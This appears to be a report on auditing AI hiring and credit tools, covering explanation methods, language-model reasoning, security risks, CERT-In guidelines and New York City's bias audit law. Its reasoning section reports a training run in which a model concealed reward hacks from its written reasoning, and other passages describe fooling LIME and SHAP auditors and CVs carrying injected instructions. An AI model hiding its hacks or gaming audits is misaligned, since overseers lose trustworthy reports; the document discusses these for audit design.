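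Agreement between explanation methods is easy to measure and often poor. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and the direction of their effect, so the researchers based their measures on these. If one method ranks income, postcode and debt highest, in that order, and another ranks postcode, income and savings, they share two of their top three inputs, which gives a feature agreement of 0.67. The rank agreement is zero because no input has the same rank in both lists.

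The study compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, where each word is an input, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Feature agreement, the share of top-five inputs that two methods have in common, looked better on COMPAS. But COMPAS has only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and the agreement could not fall below 0.6. A protocol that sets a minimum level of agreement should compare it with the agreement that random rankings would produce.

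Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. An auditor should instead follow Sarpong and Commey's advice to check first that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat missing inputs alike, and then to increase the number of samples. The audit report should record a disagreement as a real conflict only if it persists after these steps. Agreement between two methods does not prove their explanations correct, because both can share the same flaw.

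Explanations can also differ between models that make the same decisions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used SHAP on 24 datasets to compare pairs of models that made identical predictions. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the two rankings of inputs had a correlation below 0.5. Explanations were usually similar for models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both types rated a defendant high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear model.

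Both explanations may be correct, because two models can make the same yes-or-no decisions in different ways. But the finding means that auditors cannot use the common shortcut of explaining a simple stand-in model and attributing its reasons to the real one. A seller who replaces one type of model with another should also repeat the explanation tests, even if every decision in the test set stays the same.

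### Testing whether an explanation helps people

An explanation can be faithful and stable but still useless to the person reading it. To test explanations meant for recruiters, the auditor could give three groups of recruiters the same set of recommendations, including some known errors. One group would see no explanations, another the real ones, and the third explanations taken from other candidates' files. If the real explanations work, the recruiters who see them should catch more errors than either of the other groups. If recruiters trust the mismatched explanations just as much, the explanations are only making them more confident.

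Explanations for applicants need a different test. The auditor could ask applicants what they would change after reading the explanation, then run the changed application through the model. This measures whether they have learned something true about the system, which asking them if the explanation was clear would not. Sarpong and Commey note that tests with real users and tasks remain rare, partly because of the cost. A protocol could require one such study for each product and type of explanation, instead of one for each employer.

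### Explanations that hide discrimination

All of these tests are harder when the organisation being audited wants to deceive the auditor. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could make a discriminatory model look harmless. LIME and the version of SHAP the researchers attacked test a model on artificial variations of a case, which look different from real records. The researchers trained a program to tell the two apart, then used it to send real records to a model that decided by race or sex alone and artificial ones to a model that used something harmless.

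On the COMPAS data, the biased model labelled every Black defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. After the attack, LIME ranked an invented, irrelevant input as the most important one for every defendant in the test set, although the combined model made exactly the same decisions as the biased one. The attack was less effective against SHAP. It displaced race from first place for 84 per cent of defendants, and the combined model matched the biased one's decisions 91 per cent of the time. On German credit data, where the biased model used only the applicant's sex, the attack succeeded for 91 per cent of test cases with LIME and 85 per cent with SHAP.

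*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack, but a protocol can reduce the danger without a better explanation method. An auditor who compared selection rates would have caught the COMPAS model's bias, because no Black defendant received the favourable label. A matched pair that differed only in race would probably have revealed it too, since a real record with one changed entry still looks real. An auditor with white-box access could have found the program that sorted the records. A protocol should therefore never accept an explanation as evidence that a system does not discriminate. Heavy reliance on race in an explanation is a reason to investigate, but the group measures and paired tests are necessary even if race is missing from the list.

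### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is not necessarily an accurate record of what caused the answer, because the model was trained to produce text that leads to well-rated answers. When such a model screens a CV, the text can look like a good explanation because it is in plain language, mentions the candidate's actual experience and doesn't have to be inferred by a separate program. It can also affect the answer, because the model uses what it has written.

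Paired tests can reveal when a system's written reasoning omits a cause of its decision. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and the decision differs in 60 pairs. When the auditor submits 1,000 pairs of identical CVs, the decision differs in 20, so roughly 40 of the 60 differences come from the names. If the written reasoning always discusses qualifications and never the name, it has left out the cause in those cases. Where the service allows it, the auditor can also insert an error into the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer almost never changes, the reasoning probably did not produce it.

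Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google disclosed an example in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa (2026) presented in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs in the solutions, the number of unmentioned hacks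 roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one developer and a small run. At the start, the model had mentioned almost nine in ten of its hacks, so an auditor who read the reasoning would have learned about most of them. In hiring, a developer who penalises a model for writing about an applicant's sex may stop it from mentioning sex without stopping sex from affecting its decisions. The auditor should ask the developer whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning, and place less weight on the reasoning if it did or if the developer will not answer.

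Some of a model's reasoning may never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) reposts a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. An auditor can use written reasoning as a source of leads and as a record of what the operator saw. A protocol should not count written reasoning as a faithful explanation unless it has passed tests like these on the version in use.

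### What the law and the standards require

Existing texts cover who should receive an explanation in much more detail than how to test one. The international specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, is guidance and has no pass mark. NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closer to a set of audit criteria. Its principles are that a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience should be able to understand them, that they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and that the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. The second principle corresponds to usefulness and the third to faithfulness. The fourth suggests another simple test, in which the auditor submits CVs in a language the tool does not support and checks whether it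 warns the recruiter or scores them anyway. NIST sets no thresholds or procedures for testing any of the four principles.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her credit insufficient. The court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

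That last remark favours counterfactuals, which auditors can also check more directly than other explanations. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that people find clear but that misdescribes the model. Under the ruling, a company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The ruling did not choose an attribution method or set an acceptable level of error, so a company can still send an explanation whose accuracy nobody has measured.

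Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, including those for hiring and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It can apply even if a human made the final choice, as is common in hiring, and the explanation must then cover the human's part too. If a recruiter rejected a candidate whom the tool had scored highly, even accurate Shapley values would explain the tool's score but not the rejection.

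An employer who rents a hiring tool may be unable to explain its scores without the seller's help. Verma and colleagues note that the Act has no specific rules or techniques for achieving explainability in an audit. A European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). An audit protocol can fill part of the gap by sampling letters that applicants have received. The auditor would re-run each case on the recorded version of the system, check every reason and counterfactual stated in the letter, and publish the share that proved wrong.

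### Requiring readable models instead

Much of this testing would be unnecessary if developers used interpretable models. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that they should do so for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models. She reasoned that a post hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. If the model is a points table, the auditor can check the reasons in a letter by adding up the points, and the attack on LIME and SHAP does not apply because there is no separate explanation to manipulate.

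The usual objection to requiring readable models is that they may be less accurate. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models often achieve higher accuracy than simple ones, while Rudin holds that the difference is often small where the data consist of meaningful, structured facts. The difference can vary between systems, and a developer can measure it. If an opaque credit model makes 8,000 correct decisions out of 10,000 and a readable one makes 7,950, the lender would have to argue that 50 more correct decisions are worth more than reasons that anyone can check. If the readable model makes only 7,000, the lender has a much stronger case for the opaque one, because the readable model makes 1,000 more errors and a clear explanation does not correct a wrong refusal.

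A readable model still needs the other parts of an audit. A table that deducts points for career breaks is clear and may still disadvantage women. People can also trust a simple model too much. Krishna and colleagues cite a study which found that supposedly interpretable models can leave people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. And a model can look readable when its inputs are not. If a language model rates "communication skills" from 1 to 10 and a points table uses the rating, the decision still depends on an opaque earlier step.

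A ban on opaque models would therefore be too broad, but it would be reasonable to require developers to compare them with readable ones. For systems that decide from a few dozen recorded facts, as many credit and welfare systems do, the protocol could require the developer to build the best readable model it can and test both models on the same data. The developer could keep the opaque model only if it performed better by a margin fixed in advance. CV screening depends more on free text, so a fully readable model may be impossible. But a language model could be limited to extracting facts such as qualifications and years of experience, and a published points table could determine the decision. The auditor could then compare the extracted facts with the CVs and report the error rate for each group.

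## Security: what belongs in the same audit

A bias test describes the system as it was when it was tested. If someone later alters the model or its settings, the tool can start to favour different people while the audit report stays the same. Suppose a CV-screening tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women during an audit, an impact ratio of 1. Someone then tampers with the tool, and it selects 500 of the next 1,000 men and 300 of the next 1,000 women. The women's impact ratio is now 0.6, but an employer who watches only the total will still see 800 candidates selected.

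Tampering before the audit is harder to notice because it can corrupt the evidence. In a notice of 20 November 2026 in its *Advisories*, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, reported that attackers had changed the business records behind payments and then let the normal approval process send the money. Such payments can pass the usual checks because the checks rely on the altered records. An auditor who calculates selection rates from altered hiring records has the same problem. The remedy is to compare a sample of the records with something the tamperer probably could not reach, such as the emails that candidates received.

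Under CERT-In's July 2025 rules, a cybersecurity audit is an assessment at a single point in time, and the auditee should not change the code after receiving the certificate, according to Mondaq's *What Do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 Mean for Your Business?*. For an AI system, this restriction would also have to cover the training data, prompts and cut-offs.

### Four classes of risk

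Training data are corrupted when someone adds, removes or relabels examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Deceptive inputs cause an error in one case without changing the model, as when a CV contains text that a language model treats as an instruction. Extraction means using a system's outputs to recover personal data from its training set or to copy the model. Compromised components are faulty or malicious parts that the developer obtained elsewhere, such as a pretrained model or a software library.

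| Class | Evidence the auditor asks for |
|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | The origin of each dataset, who could change it, and a log of changes |
| Deceptive inputs | Results of tests with misleading applications, and what the system does when it detects one |
| Extraction | Limits on queries, records of who made them, and tests for leaked personal data |
| Compromised components | A list of components with versions and suppliers, and an analysis of the code |

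Documents are often better evidence of corrupted data than more queries. A corrupted model can behave normally on almost every application and wrongly on a few. If one application in 10,000 triggers the fault, a random sample of 2,500 has about a 78 per cent chance of containing none. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, a checklist from an industry group, tells auditors to verify the contracts that govern the use of datasets and to review outside attestations such as ISO/IEC 42001 reports. The contracts can help establish where the data came from. The attestations are weaker evidence of corruption, because a well-managed company can still have an altered file.

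Deceptive inputs can distort a bias audit even if the model treats honest applicants alike. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool normally selects 40 per cent of each group. If 100 of the men submit manipulated CVs and all 100 are selected, the tool selects 460 men and 400 women, and the women's impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.87. The auditor should calculate the rates with and without the applications that look manipulated, because manipulation and model bias need different remedies.

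CERT-In's *OEM and Technology Providers Guidelines* (2026) recommend that suppliers to Indian organisations analyse their source code, the software built into their products and the risks from its dependencies. CERT-In has also published guidelines on an AI "bill of materials", a list of an AI system's parts. An employer who rents a hiring tool will rarely have such a list. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* therefore direct the auditor to the employer's contracts with its suppliers, including whether they cover legal compliance and make liability clear. The auditor still needs the missing evidence about the tool's components, which a contract can oblige the seller to provide.

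### NIST's taxonomy and the European draft

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives auditors a common vocabulary for these risks. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the system's life cycle. For systems that predict or classify, the main types are poisoning of the training data or the model, evasion through deceptive inputs, and attacks on privacy. Its separate classification for generative systems includes attacks through the supply chain and through instructions hidden in material the model processes.

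The attacker's capabilities matter most for a protocol. A job applicant can usually only submit a CV, while an employee of the seller may be able to change the training data. A finding that the system resisted attack means little unless the auditor states which of these attackers the tests imitated. NIST's taxonomy has no pass mark, but a protocol could require the auditor to label every class of attack in it as tested, untested or irrelevant, and to give a reason.

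The European draft on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, prEN 18282, is intended to support Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These threats correspond closely to NIST's classes, but Article 15 makes addressing them a legal duty. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed prEN 18282 as still in development, separately from the drafts on bias, logging and transparency.

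A usable standard would have to specify how hard a tester must try and how many successful attacks amount to a failure, because Article 15 does not. Suppose an auditor tries 500 misleading applications and none succeeds. If the 500 were a random sample of all such applications, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.6 per cent would succeed. But attackers look for whatever works instead of choosing at random, and a method the auditor did not try may work every time. A security result therefore needs a description of the auditor's methods and effort, rather than the confidence interval that a bias result needs.

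### CERT-In's guidelines of November 2026

CERT-In issued its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines* on 4 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), they apply to AI systems in every sector and sort them into four risk tiers: low, moderate, high and critical. The tier depends on how severe a security incident would be, how autonomously the system makes decisions, how sensitive, extensive and exposed the affected data are, and whether the organisation could reverse the damage.

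Business Standard links the tiers to the depth, frequency and independence of the audit, and to the amount of documentation, human oversight, monitoring and reporting required. These make more sense as consequences of a tier than as grounds for assigning one, which is how the newspaper presents them, because nobody can decide how deep an audit should go before knowing the risk. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that start-ups face the same requirements as everyone else in the upper two tiers, high-risk and critical.

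A program that drafts interview questions would probably fall into a low tier, and one that rejects thousands of applicants by itself would fall into a higher one. But these factors mostly measure the harm from a security incident. A tool that holds little sensitive data and leaves the final choice to a recruiter could also fall into a low tier, even if it recommended women at half the rate of men. A protocol that used the tiers to decide how deeply to test for bias would have to add another factor, such as how many people the system affects and what they could lose.

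The guidelines reduce this problem by requiring audits at every tier to cover nine domains, including bias and fairness, explainability, governance, data quality and privacy, and model risk management. Naming fairness as a domain does not settle which measure an auditor should use, and India's TEC 57050 also leaves that choice to its users.

The guidelines also call for continuous monitoring, which CERT-In (2026) had already recommended in its May blueprint on AI-assisted attacks, along with ongoing audits and testing. An employer could monitor for bias by comparing selection rates every week. But if each weekly check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 per cent. The protocol therefore needs a stricter alarm threshold for weekly checks than for the audit itself, and an alarm should lead to an investigation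 before anyone calls it an attack.

Organisations must report every AI-related security incident to CERT-In within six hours. That may be long enough to confirm that someone has stolen a password, but it is rarely long enough to find out whether a sudden drop in the selection rate for women came from tampering, a software update or a different set of applicants. A protocol should therefore allow a short provisional report and specify what event starts the six-hour period and whether the seller or the employer must file. ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard on what AI incident reports should contain, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

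Organisations must keep their logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all their AI components. Without synchronised clocks, an auditor may be unable to tell whether someone changed a cut-off before or after the tool rejected a candidate. Organisations must also keep training data, settings, prompts and system changes traceable and independently verifiable throughout the system's life.

Keeping logs for 180 days is too short for a yearly bias audit. Mondaq's *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines* gives one audit a year as the minimum under the July 2025 rules. If an employer receives 2,500 applications evenly over the year and deletes its logs after 180 days, the auditor will find logs for only about 1,230. If the measured impact ratio is 0.80 and four men apply for every woman, the ratio's 95% interval widens from 0.70–0.92 to about 0.66–0.97. Employers may keep hiring records elsewhere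 for longer, but those records may not show which version of the tool made each decision. The protocol should require decision logs to be kept until the next audit is complete, with names and other direct identifiers stored separately.

The legal status of the new guidelines is unclear. Hindustan Times reports that CERT-In did not state the legal provision behind them, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them. By contrast, AZB & Partners (2025) trace the July 2025 audit rules to CERT-In's powers under section 70B of the Information Technology Act. CERT-In also used that section for its April 2022 directions, which already require organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours and to keep logs for 180 days. Those two duties would largely still apply even if the new guidelines were only advisory.

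The fairness and explainability domains have much weaker support, because India still has no comprehensive AI law (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). Companies may comply anyway. Walia, Chandra and Prakash (2026) sensibly advise clients to treat the May blueprint, which is not binding either, as an "indicator of evolving regulatory expectations", but a rejected applicant cannot enforce those expectations.

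### When explanations and audit files become the risk

Some security measures conflict with explainability, because a good explanation reveals something about the model. If a credit model is a weighted sum, the attribution for income equals the weight on income multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the baseline. An applicant who knows the baseline can work out the weight. Each explanation of a more complex model reveals less, but many explanations together can help someone copy the model or find inputs that cause it to make errors.

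Explanations can also disclose other people's data. A lender might explain a refusal by showing the most similar applicant it accepted. If it shows a real record, the rejected applicant learns a stranger's income and debts. An artificial example avoids this as long as it does not closely reproduce someone in the training data.

Security concerns don't justify refusing explanations to applicants, who need far less detail than the auditor. A protocol can give the auditor a separate account under a confidentiality agreement, so that limits on public queries don't block the audit. Secrecy is also a poor defence for a points table, because the best protection against false claims is checking candidates' qualifications.

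The auditor's own files are a more serious danger. They may combine applicants' names, ethnic origins and results with a list of unfixed security faults. CERT-In's November notice reports that attackers have used AI-driven tools for automated reconnaissance and unauthorised access against targets including technology service providers and research institutions. A small audit firm with several clients' files would be an attractive target.

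Copies of audit reports held elsewhere add to the risk. According to Lawrbit's *Comprehensive Guidelines for Cybersecurity Audits*, auditors in India must send their reports and metadata to CERT-In within five days. PIB, the government's press office, counts 231 audit organisations on CERT-In's approved list, so CERT-In could end up holding a catalogue of weaknesses across the country. Central filing helps a regulator notice a fault that many organisations share. But the reports should contain no applicant records, and CERT-In should store details of unrepaired faults separately.

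An audit is safest when the auditor holds as few of the auditee's records as possible, which is another reason to run the tests on the auditee's computers. However, a second auditor may later need those records to check the result. The auditee could keep a sealed copy while the auditor keeps only its cryptographic hash. If the auditee loses the copy, or the copy no longer matches the hash, the earlier result should lapse.

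Even published totals can reveal an individual's result. If one report shows that the tool selected 16 of 49 disabled applicants, and an update shows 17 of 50 after one late application, anyone who knows who applied late can tell that the tool selected that person. The public version should combine or withhold figures for very small groups, and the regulator should receive the full figures so that the auditee cannot use privacy to hide a disparity.

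### One audit or several

Separate specialist audits have clear advantages. A security specialist may know little about impact ratios, and few statisticians can examine a compromised software library. A security team may also need to test a repair the same day, while a bias auditor may wait months for enough applicants. The findings should also go to different readers, because applicants should see the selection rates but publishing an unrepaired fault could help an attacker.

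But separate audits can miss problems that involve both security and bias. A security auditor who finds altered training labels may restore the file without checking which applicants the altered model rejected. A bias auditor who sees the selection rate for women fall may blame the applicant pool. The two may also test different versions of the system, neither of which may be the one in use.

Security fixes can also create bias. NIST warns that making a model more resistant to attack can make it less accurate and less fair. Suppose an employer adds a filter against manipulated CVs, and it wrongly blocks 2 per cent of applications from native speakers and 12 per cent from everyone else, perhaps because it reacts to unusual wording. If the tool selects 40 per cent of the remaining applications in each group, the overall selection rates are 39.2 and 35.2 per cent, an impact ratio of 0.90. The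 security audit would record an improvement, and only a new bias test would reveal the disparity. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) recommend a new independent assessment after a significant change, and adding a filter that rejects applicants should count as one.

A single engagement with separate specialist teams would keep most of the advantages of both combined and separate audits. The teams would share one system description, set of access rights, version fingerprint and change log, so small firms would not have to supply the same evidence twice. The security team would first check that the records and the model were intact. If it could not confirm this, the bias team could still publish its figures, but the verdict on bias would be "not established".

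Each team should then give its own verdict. If an auditor averaged a security score of 95 and a fairness score of 45, the system would get a respectable 70, and a rejected applicant couldn't tell from it that the fairness score was low.

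## Publication and enforcement: the record of New York City's bias audit law

Even a careful audit does little for a rejected applicant if nobody publishes or checks the report. The main evidence on how publication and checking work in practice comes from Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law specifies the audit's calculations but leaves most other choices to employers and auditors. Few employers have published audits, the published ones are hard to compare, and by mid-2025 the city had barely checked them.

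### What the law requires and omits

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the city council that the law prohibits employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool.

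According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must also state which characteristics the tool assesses and that candidates can request an alternative process. But the employer has to grant such a request only if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024).

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching the law, although the employer may be breaching anti-discrimination laws, which other agencies enforce. No authority approves the auditors, and no central register holds their reports. The audit covers sex and race or ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. As Cen and Alur note, the rules also let auditors decide how they access the tool, what evidence they collect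 and how they interpret it.

The largest gap concerns which tools the law covers. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring tool. The first gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, the interview 30 and references 30, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score and the interview 35 per cent each and references 30, so it needs no audit, because the score has no more weight than the interview. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt.

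### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers found two more audits after checking the students' findings and writing to the employers.

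In total, 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The employers came mainly from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the study covers few low-paid jobs. The list also included firms that the researchers already knew had published audits, which probably raised the count.

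The 95 per cent of employers without a visible audit did not necessarily all break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may never have heard of the law. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have sent its notices by email, have posted the documents where nobody finds them, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York in order to comply, but still used them elsewhere.

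Wright and colleagues would remove most of this discretion by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would make the rule much easier to enforce. It would also require audits of tools that barely affect decisions, and employers would lose one reason to rely on the tools less.

### What the published audits contain

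For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditing firms. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

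At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits, whereas in the Cornell study only nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3 per cent, were below 0.8. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Reporting only the share of acceptable ratios can therefore make a set of audits look better than it is.

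Auditors did not apply the city's formula consistently. Under that formula no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits had at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the reference, for example after excluding small ones. Some reports also gave selection rates that did not match the counts in the same table. A regulator could use a simple program to reject reports with inconsistent numbers.

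The audits differed more in their data than in their calculations. Three-quarters of the reports used historical records, 16 per cent used test data, and the remaining 9 per cent did not make clear which. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the impact ratios calculated from those scores did not measure how the tool treats applicants.

Historical records could also be misleading, because the rules let an employer rely on records pooled from several users of the same tool. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer whose website they were on. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies appeared to repeat results from the same analyses. The rules on pooling may allow this, but a reader who compares these reports is probably looking at the same evidence several times.

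In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or their race or ethnicity. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are missing, its selection rate lies between these limits:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

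Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 190 of 500 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.95. Another 200 applicants did not give their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 190 ÷ 700, or 27 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.68. In the published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing demographic data, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption.

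Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. They also recommend publishing the selection rate of applicants who did not disclose their group, which the rules do not require. In the example, a tool that selected 80 of the 200 would have a women's ratio of 0.96 even if all 200 were women. The ratio could still be low if most of the 80 were men and most of the 120 rejected were women, but readers would know that the tool had not rejected everyone who left the question blank.

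Some companies drew far stronger conclusions than their audits could support. One seller wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not seem to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools despite lacking demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

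### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, calling the system "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but DCWP received only two about automated hiring tools in that period (Hoodline, 2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 phone line, 75 per cent of their calls about such tools never reached DCWP. An operator told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

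Misrouted calls can explain only part of why there were so few complaints. If both complaints came by telephone and three in four real calls were also misrouted, people would have tried to complain only about eight times in two years. A more likely cause is that applicants seldom know a tool has scored them. Even the Cornell students, who had training and a list of employers, often found nothing after clicking through an average of 17 pages to look for a notice and 19 to look for an audit.

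DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential breaches. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and conducted the ones with repeated HireVue results. The city's reviewers had a formal workbook for such checks and could have consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that they didn't use the workbook or consult the office.

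The 17 findings are potential breaches, and a full investigation might clear some of the companies. The more serious weakness is that all 32 companies came from lists, made by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers with published audits. The review therefore missed employers that had published nothing, and only the more cooperative ones risked being found in breach.

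Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller found that DCWP could do so but rarely did. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which supports the Comptroller's view, though the firm was mainly describing consumer protection cases. A future law should state explicitly that the regulator can open its own investigations, because employers have little reason to fear a regulator that relies on complaints from people who do not know they have been scored.

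In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and attributed its reliance on complaints to limited resources. The first point is a poor defence, because the agency had scarcely looked for evidence. DCWP fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and promised to track complaints, monitor the yearly deadline, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It would not commit to finding out why complaints were so rare, looking for breaches that nobody had reported, or fully investigating the potential breaches the Comptroller had found. The main weakness therefore remains, because DCWP cannot find employers about whom nobody complains by handling complaints better.

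### What changed in 2026

DCWP wrote that reply before its leadership changed. Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani appoints pro labor lawyer to run worker protection agency* (2025) reports that the incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani, blamed a lack of money for the city's failure to enforce existing laws and said he would double the agency's budget. His commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By November 2026, according to WilmerHale, DCWP had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm was advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

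Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The agency therefore has much more capacity than it had during the Comptroller's review. But its early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, which compete with bias audits for staff. The new division could usefully start by identifying large employers that use scoring software but have published no audit, and asking them why.

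### A first step, and the risk of lawsuits

Defenders of the law can point out that it was the first of its kind. Wright and colleagues criticise it heavily but think it is starting to work, because employers now have to measure their tools' results and consider whether they need the tools at all. The law has also created a market for auditors, some of whom, like Lam and colleagues, examine governance and risk assessment as well as doing the required calculations. Researchers were able to find these faults by studying 116 public audits that would not exist without the law.

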